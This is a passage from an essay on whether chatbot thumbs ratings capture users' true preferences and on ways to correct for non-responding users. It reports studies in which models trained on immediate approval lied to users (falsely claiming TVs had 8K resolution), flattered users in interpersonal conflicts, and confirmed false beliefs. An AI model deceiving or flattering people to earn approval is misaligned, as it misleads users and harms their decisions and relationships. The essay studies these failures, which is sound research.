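- **Continued use.** They return the next day for help with the sister's reply, or they never open the chatbot again.
- **Welfare.** A year later they are lonelier, whether or not they connect this with the message.

These four can also conflict. The user might regret the message and still use the chatbot daily, or be glad they sent it and be worse off. After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but this left open what it would measure.

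### Manifest and true preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a form of preference utilitarianism, held that morality should aim to satisfy people's true preferences rather than their manifest ones. In his essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), manifest preferences are those people show in what they choose and say, even when they are misinformed, careless or upset. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a fit state to choose.

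Harsanyi's later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* uses the terms "actual preferences" and "informed preferences" and discusses drug addiction. Addiction is an obvious test case because someone can choose a drug every day and still wish they had never started.

A thumbs rating is a manifest preference, and it can fall short on each of Harsanyi's conditions. A user who approves of an answer about tax may not know that it is wrong, may have thought about it for only a second, or may have been furious with the tax office at the time. Users often learn the facts and calm down later. But they also forget what the chatbot told them, or come to defend a decision because they made it, so a later preference can be further from their true preference than the rating was.

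### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company can misread its users even if it only wants to make them happy. Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

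The model divides a user into an impulsive self and a long-run self, who together go through a stream of items such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the long-run self decides whether to stay. After each item, the long-run self still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. It gains v from each of those and nothing from any others. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing.

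Once the long-run self has had enough, the user still reads another p/(1 − p) items on average before one fails to tempt them. A visit therefore has

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The table shows some invented cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | Items wanted | Items read | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Tempting | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
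| Very tempting | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | −4 |
| Not tempting, but more useful | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

Users gain seven times as much from the more useful content as from the tempting content, but a company that tracks only use sees 14 items for both. When the content is very tempting, a visit isn't worth making, and a long-run self who foresees this will stop visiting. Use can therefore rise steadily as the benefit falls, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

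A stream of videos is more like a bowl of chips than a chatbot is, because a chatbot normally waits for the user to type. A chatbot that ends every answer with an offer to do something more is closer to the chips. The model is purely theoretical, so it can't show how often use and benefit diverge in practice. But the same reasoning applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people click on impulse, a company can collect more thumbs-ups while giving users less of what they want in the long run.

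### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much ratings change when people learn the outcome. They had 200 people shop in a pretend online store. Each participant had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features. They asked a chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

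Participants used one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained one on feedback that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on feedback the customers gave after seeing how the purchase turned out.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |
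| Benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price. People who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet the two chatbots' first ratings differed by only 0.05 in favour of the worse chatbot, which is well within the margin of error.

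First ratings correlated significantly with the benefit score among people who used the better chatbot, but not among those who used the worse one. If this holds more widely, ratings are a reasonable guide to honest chatbots but a poor guide to dishonest ones, where companies most need them.

An immediate rating depends on the user's forecast of how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that forecast. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% sure it is telling the truth, the purchase seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer that none of the televisions is suitable leads to no purchase, which is worth 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the lie, although the purchase is actually worth −1. One model that Liang and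 colleagues trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The participants had their requirement from the start, so their ratings fell because they learned something new, not because they wanted something different. The experiment separates these two causes unusually well, but it is unlike most advice because nobody spent their own money and the outcome was a simple fact that participants learned within minutes. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage never learns what would have happened otherwise. The 64% is also not an estimate for commercial chatbots, because the models were small and companies don't train on immediate approval alone.

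### Advice that takes the user's side

Conflicts between people rarely have an outcome as clear as a missing feature on a television. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how flattering advice about such conflicts affects people's judgement and whether they like it.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on a Reddit forum, where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable",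 and the other to treat them as the opposite.

The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
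| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but all went in the same direction. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dilemma. Of those who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

People didn't seem to notice that the flattering version was biased, since they described it as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher when they thought a person wrote it, but the label made no significant difference to how much the text swayed them. A user can therefore rate an answer lower and still be just as influenced by it.

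The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. So the results can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them less so. In the third experiment, nobody had established that the participants were in the wrong, so some may have been right not to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues found that people like advice that makes them less willing to make peace, which is worrying. But they didn't ask participants again a week later, so the experiments don't establish that people come to regret advice they rated highly. A participant who never apologised might look back on the advice with gratitude.

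Ordinary chatbots also side with users without being told to. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts of this kind, all from writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Thumbs ratings from Claude's users

Anthropic has evidence that these experiments lack, namely thumbs ratings that people gave in their own conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a team led by a different Sharma from the author of *Feedback by Design* looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential". They meant conversations that could lead users to believe something false, let Claude make their moral judgements, or let it decide or act for them where their own values were at stake. Language models did the classification:

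1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe.
3. Where it found a moderate or severe risk, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

For example, the risk of false beliefs counts as mild if Claude leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected, and as severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had a severe risk of this kind. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

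The researchers then applied the same grades to more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, the positivity rate was higher in conversations with a moderate or severe risk than in the ratings overall. The pattern was the same across subject areas, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

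Ratings differed greatly depending on how the harm had turned out. Some users had come to believe things such as that the police were secretly watching them, and had acted on these beliefs, for example by ending a relationship. Most still held the beliefs, and these conversations had a higher positivity rate than the baseline. Other users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me", and their conversations had a positivity rate far below the baseline.

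Thumbs ratings may still miss harm that users regret. The researchers often identified these cases by the regret itself, so low ratings are unsurprising. They could also detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. If someone gave a thumbs-up, sent a message, lost a friend and never reopened the chat, the rating would stay positive and the researchers would record a risk but no harm.

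Time is less likely to correct the ratings of the users who kept their false beliefs. They might give another thumbs-up if asked again a month later.

### How far to trust the Anthropic result

The ratings are observational, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a less flattering answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm their beliefs may be generous raters. The grading is also approximate. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and grading a mild conversation as moderate would put it in the wrong group.

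The people who rate may also have changed. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during the year, especially from about June 2025, even within the subjects where such risks were most common. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people were rating. They suggest that better models could cause such a rise by giving people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. Suppose 30 of 1,000 ratings concern risky conversations and 400 concern ordinary failures. Cutting those failures to 100 would raise the risky share from 3% to 4.3% without changing the number of risky conversations.

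Changes over time could even produce the higher positivity rate for risky conversations. Suppose, using invented figures, that users gave a thumbs-up in 60% of all ratings in the first half of the year and 80% in the second, and that risky conversations grew from 2% to 6% of the ratings. If users rated risky conversations like any others at the time, the positivity rate for the year would be 75% for risky conversations and 70% overall. Checking each subject area separately would not rule out this kind of effect.

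Even so, the finding is worth taking seriously, because Cheng and colleagues found much the same in randomized experiments. Random assignment rules out the explanation that people who like flattery are generous raters, while the high ratings in Anthropic's data came from real users who weren't paid to take part. Neither study has both strengths, but two different errors would be unlikely to produce the same answer.

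Anthropic's usual training seems to restrain this preference without reversing it. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering behaviour. They then used a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. A reward model trained only on thumbs ratings might well have selected disempowering answers more often, though the researchers didn't test one.

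### Do satisfied users come back?

Return visits are easier to measure than regret. Han and colleagues studied whether new Meta AI users' reactions on their first day were related to whether they were active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent and how often they had generated images.

Each odds ratio in the table is for an increase of ten percentage points in the first-day reaction. The last column assumes that 30% of users would otherwise have returned.

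| First-day reaction | Odds ratio | Share who return |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

All three associations were statistically significant but small, and ten percentage points is a big difference when hearts are so rare. Someone who got ten answers on the first day and left one heart would differ by that much from someone who left none.

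The associations also don't show that more hearts cause more return visits. A newcomer who is excited about chatbots is probably more likely to leave a heart and also more likely to come back. If so, training a model to earn more hearts could succeed without making users more likely to return.

Han and colleagues treat the link between hearts and return visits as evidence that hearts reflect long-term satisfaction, and it was one of their reasons for training on hearts. This inference is reasonable if people return because the chatbot helped them, but people also return out of habit, because the app is already on their phone, or because they have come to depend on it. Someone who only needed a wedding speech can be delighted with it and never return.

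In an extreme example from Anthropic's data, one group of users consulted Claude compulsively about everything from legal problems to whether to shower before eating. They kept coming back even after saying they meant to act independently. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self stayed after the long-run self had decided to leave. Measuring satisfaction by return visits would place these people among the most satisfied users.

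Ratings and return visits can agree with each other and both be misleading. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery raised both people's ratings and their stated intention to return. The same happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A company that checks one measure against the other will find that they agree, but may learn little about whether users are better off.

There is less direct evidence about welfare. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use from 2025, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being or psychosocial health. These results aren't evidence of harm, and a chatbot can be useful for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet without making people happier. But they are a reason to doubt that a chatbot's personal advice improves people's lives just because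 people like it.

### Who may say which preference is the true one?

An obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. If a user liked an answer, a company or researcher who says the user didn't really want it is substituting their own judgement for the user's. Harsanyi's definition makes this worse in one respect, because it defines true preferences as what a person would want if they knew everything and reasoned perfectly. Nobody can observe that, so a company could claim that almost any policy satisfies its users' true preferences.

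Later preferences can at least be observed, but they can also be wrong. If a chatbot recommends an operation that succeeds 95% of the time and the operation fails, the patient may rate the advice badly, although it was good given what anyone knew. Someone who bets their savings on a horse because a chatbot told them to will rate the advice highly if the horse wins. This kind of luck mostly averages out over many users, provided that unlucky users are as likely as lucky ones to give a second rating, but it remains a serious problem for judging any single answer.

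The preference at the time also matters in its own right. Someone who can't sleep the night before a funeral may want comfort from a chatbot, and that comfort is real even if the conversation embarrasses them a week later. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that only the long-run self's preferences count. If their model also counted enjoyment in the moment, the tempting content would be an improvement whenever the user enjoyed the extra items more than what they would otherwise have been doing. A preference utilitarian could count both the wish for comfort and the later embarrassment, and neither would automatically outweigh the other.

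Some people may also want to hand over decisions even after careful thought, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect this instead of a short-term lapse. By their definition, deference is harmful only if it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit the person's own values. This is a good answer to the objection in principle, but Claude graded single conversations, and people's values are usually hard to see in those. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to their boyfriend may have lost confidence in their own judgement, or may just dislike writing messages.

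The objection is weakest when a user learns something relevant to a goal they already had. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment wanted an 8K television before, during and after the conversation. Giving their second rating more weight doesn't impose anyone else's values on them, because they were still judging the chatbot by their own standard, with better information.

The case for accepting a user's approval in the moment is stronger when the user's goal has since changed, and stronger still when only an outsider thinks the user was wrong. Someone who wouldn't apologise to a friend, and is still glad a year later, wanted the same thing at both times. Researchers may think, perhaps rightly, that this person should have apologised, but they can't base that on what the person really wanted. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o after months of using it are in a similar position.

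Deciding what to train a chatbot on is different from deciding what users may have. If a company leaves a thumbs-up out of the training data, the user can still ask for flattery and get it. Including the rating and leaving it out both affect the default that everyone receives. Asking the same person again later, perhaps with a short survey, is less paternalistic than asking an annotator, because the user remains the judge.

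Users who still believe a delusion are the hardest case, since they may rate the conversation just as favourably a second time. Under Harsanyi's test, their approval doesn't count as a true preference because it rests on a false belief, but someone other than the user has to decide that the belief is false. That is easy when a man thinks the intelligence services are sending him messages through his router. It is much harder when a woman thinks her partner is manipulating her and Claude has heard only her side. A company can justify refusing to reward the chatbot for agreeing with the man by pointing to the danger to him and to the people he suspects, without claiming to know what he would want if he were well. But a thumbs-up from the woman doesn't show whether the chatbot is feeding a false suspicion or helping her to recognise abuse.

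## Can the preferences of silent users be recovered?

Survey researchers typically account for people who don't respond by giving extra weight to similar people who do. A company can do the same with thumbs ratings. This works if silent users feel the same way as the similar users who do rate, but the ratings alone can't show whether they do.

### Giving rare ratings more weight

Inverse propensity weighting weights each rating in proportion to one divided by the probability that the user would rate the conversation. If one group of users rates one conversation in 500, each of their ratings represents 500 conversations.

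In the earlier example of an update that suited companionship but not work, users rated 2% of companionship conversations and 0.2% of work conversations, so the weights are 1/0.02 = 50 for companionship ratings and 1/0.002 = 500 for work ratings.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight | Weighted thumbs-up | Weighted thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 180 | 20 | 50 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
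| Work | 108 | 72 | 500 | 54,000 | 36,000 |
| All | 288 | 92 | – | 63,000 | 37,000 |

Weighting lowers the positivity rate from 75.8% to 63%, which is exactly the share of conversations that were satisfactory. However, the margin of error grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6.5, because 180 work ratings now carry 90% of the weight. A careless click at work also counts ten times as much as one in a companionship chat.

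Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this method to recommender systems, the programs that choose films or songs for people. In one test, they filled in a table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then revealed 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to appear. They used the visible ratings to estimate the average errors of two sets of predictions, which were actually 0.102 and 0.026. Without weighting, the estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked better. Weighting the ratings gave the correct error for both. But Schnabel and colleagues set the propensities themselves, so they knew the correct weights.

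### When the weights fail

Suppose that satisfied work users click twice as often as dissatisfied ones. The 180 work ratings might then consist of 135 thumbs-ups and 45 thumbs-downs. Users still rate 0.2% of work conversations overall, so the company uses the same weights as before and gets

(180 × 50 + 135 × 500) / 100,000 = 76.5%.

True satisfaction is still 63%. Weighting has helped a little, since the raw positivity rate would be 82.9%, but most of the error remains.

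The correct weights would be 400 for a satisfied work user and 800 for a dissatisfied one. The company can't work these out, because many different situations would produce the same 180 ratings from 90,000 work conversations:

| Satisfactory work conversations | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 135 | 45 |
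| 75% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 135 | 45 |
| 90% | 0.167% | 0.5% | 135 | 45 |

Ten times as many ratings wouldn't help the company choose between these rows. The ratings are missing not at random, and *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that with such data, the quantity of interest can't be identified except in special cases.

Inverse propensity weighting therefore assumes that every conversation has some chance of being rated and that the company knows that chance, including any effect of satisfaction on it. Schnabel and colleagues show that when the second assumption fails, the method overcounts or undercounts each case by the ratio of its true chance of being rated to the estimated one. Here it counts satisfied work conversations 25% too much (0.25/0.2) and dissatisfied ones 37.5% too little (0.125/0.2).

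A company can still learn something from imperfect weights. One approach, which *PUID* (2026) describes for recommender systems, is to assume a limit on how wrong the propensities are and report a range of estimates. If satisfied work users are between half and twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, the 180 ratings are consistent with overall satisfaction between 63% and 86%. That range reflects the uncertainty in the weights, but it is too wide for most decisions.

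The weights may be more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. If satisfied work users had also clicked twice as often before the update, the weighted figure would have fallen from 81.1% to 76.5%. Both figures are too high, but the change is in the right direction, because the update did make things worse. The raw positivity rate would have risen from 76% to 82.9%. This comparison only works if the update doesn't change people's clicking habits, and an update that makes a chatbot more flattering might change them.

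### Asking a random sample

A small random sample can supply the missing information. If a company learns from one that 60% of work conversations are satisfactory, it can calculate the propensity of satisfied users with a formula that Schnabel and colleagues use:

share of ratings that are positive × overall rating rate / share who are satisfied = 0.75 × 0.2% / 0.6 = 0.25%.

This gives the correct weight of 400. The company can then train on all its thumbs ratings with the right weights, even though the random sample is far too small to train on.

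Schnabel and colleagues tried this on the Yahoo music data, with over 300,000 ratings that users had chosen to give. They estimated propensities from about 2,700 of the ratings for random songs, which reduced the mean squared error of their predictions by 48% compared with ignoring the problem. In a second experiment, where people chose coats in a pretend online shop, they estimated propensities only from facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, and the error fell by 9%. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the theory that a little random data can be as useful as a lot of demographic information.

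But choosing people at random doesn't make them answer. In Park and colleagues' study, Samsung asked every customer for a rating and most didn't give one. Suppose a chatbot company asks users to rate 10,000 randomly chosen work conversations, and the users were satisfied with 6,000 of them. If 20% of satisfied users answer but only 10% of dissatisfied ones do, the company gets 1,200 positive answers and 400 negative ones. That is 75% positive instead of the true 60%, the same error as in the thumbs ratings.

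A high response rate solves most of this. If 90% of satisfied users and 70% of dissatisfied ones respond, measured satisfaction is 66%, close to the true 60%. Even if the company knows nothing about the 1,800 people who didn't respond, it can work out that true satisfaction in the sample is between 54% and 72%. With only the thumbs ratings, the equivalent range for work conversations is 0.15% to 99.95%. But few people will respond nine times out of ten without payment, and people who are paid may judge the chatbot's answer more carefully than they would at work.

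### Predicting the missing answers

A company can predict the answers of people who don't respond, rather than pressing them to reply. YouTube does this, according to *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021), a blog post by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering there. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent on a video as valuable only if it gets four or five. It trains a model on the answers to predict everyone else's, and checks the predictions against some answers held back from training.

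This check is limited because the held-back answers also come from people who responded. In the work example, a model could match the respondents' 75% and still overestimate the figure for everyone by 15 points. Samsung's satisfaction model had the same weakness. A better check would be to try much harder to get answers from some of the people who ignored the survey, then compare those answers with the predictions.

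Predicting one person's satisfaction with a chatbot is also difficult. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used about 6,500 chatbot answers that 90 people in China had scored from 1 to 5 while planning things like trips and recipes. Language models that saw only the conversation predicted these scores poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the model also had a summary of the user's profile and earlier ratings.

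Much of that improvement seems to come from knowing how a person usually scores. Simply reusing the score that the same user gave in the most similar past case produced a correlation of 0.33. But a silent user has no past scores, so the best method in the study works only for people who have already rated.

Chat histories are available for silent users too. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model summarise the preferences of people in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In a random sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to want full answers and 36% concise ones, while the rest had no clear preference. About 85% seemed to prefer a serious tone and 5% a casual, friendly one.

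The preference for seriousness is nearly the opposite of what Meta's chatbot learned from hearts. The two groups of users probably wanted different things, so the contrast doesn't prove that the hearts were misleading. A person's requests also don't reliably show their tastes, since someone who uses ChatGPT to write cover letters will appear to like formality.

Jin and colleagues used such summaries to train a model on requests that had received no feedback. The model generated 64 answers to each request, and a reward model given the user's summary picked the best and the worst. This is close to recovering a silent user's preferences, and the trained model did better than one trained without the summaries. But the study kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, so it too left out people who never react to anything.

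### Reading the next message

Users often reveal what they think of an answer in their next message. Nam and colleagues at Google found that about 67% of conversations with the company's coding assistant had at least one follow-up message they could analyze for such reactions, while only 2% had a thumbs rating. Most follow-ups, however, express no feeling.

The other third of conversations consisted of one prompt and one answer. Some of those programmers had got what they needed and others had given up, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. It also misses the last answer in every longer conversation, which is often the one that solved the problem or made the user quit. Conversations with negative sentiment had about ten prompts, compared with four in neutral ones, so a company that counts messages instead of conversations would give frustrated users extra weight.

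How much feedback follow-up messages contain depends on how feedback is defined. Jin and colleagues classed about 27% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts that contained feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from the same collection, found feedback in about 4% of conversations. Jin and colleagues' broader definition includes messages such as "Could you provide more details?", which may express a complaint or just interest.

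Detecting feedback automatically adds its own errors. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a language model's labels with human labels for every follow-up in 109 conversations. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

### Do follow-up messages improve a model?

Liu and colleagues also tested follow-ups as training data, with mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, giving it the complaint for one set of rewrites and only the original request for the other. They then trained two small models on each set, using conversations from two sources. On a test of 80 short questions, the models trained on rewrites that used the complaint did better in three of four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On a harder test of 500 questions, they did worse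 in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder questions were already precise, so models that had learned to guess at unstated wishes followed them less closely.

The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the chatbot for helping with something it should have refused. A company that rewards every praised answer would let these users influence how the chatbot behaves.

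Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues show the model the user's follow-up and measure how it changes the probability of each word in the original answer. This avoids having to classify messages as positive or negative. If a user asks for a yes or no and gets "YES, water is wet", the complaint "I said YES or NO only" makes the extra words less likely. Training then shifts the model's probabilities in the same direction.

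The researchers started with about 20,000 real conversations but had to drop some 6,000 because the user never wrote back. They trained four small models on the remaining 14,000 or so. Scores on most tests stayed about the same or rose, usually by a few points at most, although one model got slightly worse at maths and coding.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that Liu and colleagues' way of comparing answers hid the benefit of user feedback. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. They then asked a strong language model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with feedback had worked. It chose that revision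 only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

If that is right, some tests judged by a language model understate the value of what users say. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its judgments matched a human's only weakly (kappa = 0.24). They tested only revisions, so they haven't shown that training a model on the feedback would improve it.

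They also tested two kinds of feedback on answers with deliberately planted errors. One explained the correction, and the other only stated that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. The bare statement raised the share of fixed errors by 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller, while the full explanation raised it by 9 and 32. By this measure, a thumbs-down is useful, but about a third as useful as an explanation of the correction.

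Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed about half of the real feedback because it reflected one user's wishes, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. That makes sense for correcting mistakes, but it removes much of what a preference utilitarian would look for. The same limit probably applies to training AI agents on simulated users' reactions. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) kept confirmed task completion as the main goal and found that reactions helped most in tasks where users gave a lot of feedback.

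### Asking later and counting people

Asking later lets people rate an answer once they know how things turned out, which made a large difference in the hindsight experiments. YouTube seems to have started its surveys for a similar reason. In *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, an interview from AI Podcast Clips, Goodrow connects the surveys with viewers who later wish they had gone to bed or read a book.

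However, a question inside the app reaches only users who come back, which adds to the bias from people who see the question and ignore it. If satisfied users are 1.25 times as likely as dissatisfied users to return and twice as likely to answer, they are 2.5 times as likely to be in the results, and a true satisfaction of 60% appears as 79%. Choosing the sample on the day of the conversation and contacting people by email would help, because the company would then at least know who is missing. Waiting about a week would also help slightly, because Xiu and colleagues found that a bad answer no longer had a significant effect on return visits after that time.

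A company can keep heavy users from counting more than others by averaging each person's ratings first and then averaging over people, which gives everyone who rates the same weight. Xiu and colleagues similarly gave people equal weight by sampling one request per user.

Averaging ratings per person removes only part of the bias. In the earlier example of ten heavy users and 90 light ones, the heavy users gave about 85% of the ratings. If the company counts each rating user once, it will have about ten heavy users and ten light ones, because only 11% of light users rate anything in a given month. This lowers heavy users' share from 85% to 49%, but they make up only 10% of all users. To correct the rest, the company would have to give each light user who rates about nine times the weight of a heavy one, which is inverse propensity weighting again, applied to people instead of conversations.

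A company also can't always tell which ratings come from the same person. Xiu and colleagues identified users by device, so a family sharing one phone counted as one user and somebody with two phones counted as two. On a public chatbot, someone who wanted more influence could open more accounts.

### People who chose not to say

All of these methods require a company to learn more about people who haven't offered an opinion. To weight ratings by topic, it has to find out which silent users came for companionship. To predict satisfaction well, it needs users' history, and Jin and colleagues' method writes a profile of each person. Liu and colleagues warn about privacy leaks and amplified bias, and ask others to use their method only for research.

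Inferring a silent user's opinion from their conversation may be objectionable, depending partly on why they are silent. A user who never noticed the buttons hasn't refused anything. Another may decide not to click because they know a thumbs-up sends the company the conversation. If the company then infers their opinion from that conversation, it gets around their decision. The company usually can't tell these two users apart, so it would be safest to ask for permission before drawing conclusions about individuals.

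But asking permission creates another self-selected group. Xiu and colleagues, for example, used data only from people who had agreed to have it collected and reviewed. People who refuse may well want different things from a chatbot, such as less memory and fewer personal questions. Weighting other people's ratings can't be relied on to represent them.

A company can reduce this conflict by collecting only the data it needs for the correction. To estimate how many work conversations were satisfactory, it needs broad topic labels, total counts and a random sample of people who agree to answer a question. It doesn't need a profile of every user. Such profiles mainly help with personalisation, which users can request.

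### People with nothing to reweight

Weighting the ratings can't account for people who have no chance of giving one. Users who left, for example, can't rate the current version. Their old ratings may show why they left, but not whether the latest update would bring them back. A company could contact them and survey people who have never used a chatbot, but it would then be collecting new opinions instead of correcting the ratings it has.

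People affected by someone else's conversation are harder to reach, because the company usually doesn't know who they are. Suppose 50 landlords ask a chatbot to write eviction letters and all 50 click thumbs-up. Any weighted average of their ratings will be 100% approval, whatever the 50 tenants think of the letters.

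## Can the users who rate speak for everyone a chatbot affects?

A preference utilitarian counts the preferences of the 50 tenants who receive chatbot-written eviction letters as well as those of the 50 landlords who asked for them. Peter Singer, a philosopher who defended this view for much of his career, said in an interview with The Sun Magazine that consequences are good or bad depending on whether they fulfil or thwart the preferences of "any beings affected". These beings include animals, such as the hens affected when a farmer asks a chatbot how to fit more of them into a shed, even though the farmer may click thumbs-up.

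In Singer's principle of equal consideration, as Oxford University Press summarises it, similar interests count the same whoever has them. Nobody therefore gets extra weight for being the chatbot's customer. Stronger wishes can still count for more, and a tenant's wish to keep a home is usually much stronger than a landlord's wish to save an hour on a letter.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave one of the best-known arguments for this view. Singer explains in *Practical Ethics* that for Hare a moral judgement is a prescription, closer to a command than to a statement of fact. Hare also thought moral judgements must be universalisable, according to *About Ethics*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Singer's book. A landlord who says chatbots ought to write threatening letters must therefore accept that they ought to do so even if the landlord were the tenant, with the tenant's preferences.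 Hare argued that anyone who honestly imagines being each person affected will give equal weight to equally strong preferences.

Many philosophers reject Hare's argument, but thumbs ratings would also fail weaker tests. John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, derived his principles of justice from what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would gain or lose from the result. People who didn't know whether they would be landlords or tenants would be unlikely to agree to let only the landlords rate the letters.

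### Who counts, and for how much

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants an AI system to follow the views of society has to decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

| | Preference utilitarianism | Thumbs ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Everyone affected | Users who click |
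| Measurement | What each would want if informed and calm | A click, usually soon after reading |
| Aggregation | Equal weight for equally strong preferences | Equal weight for every click |

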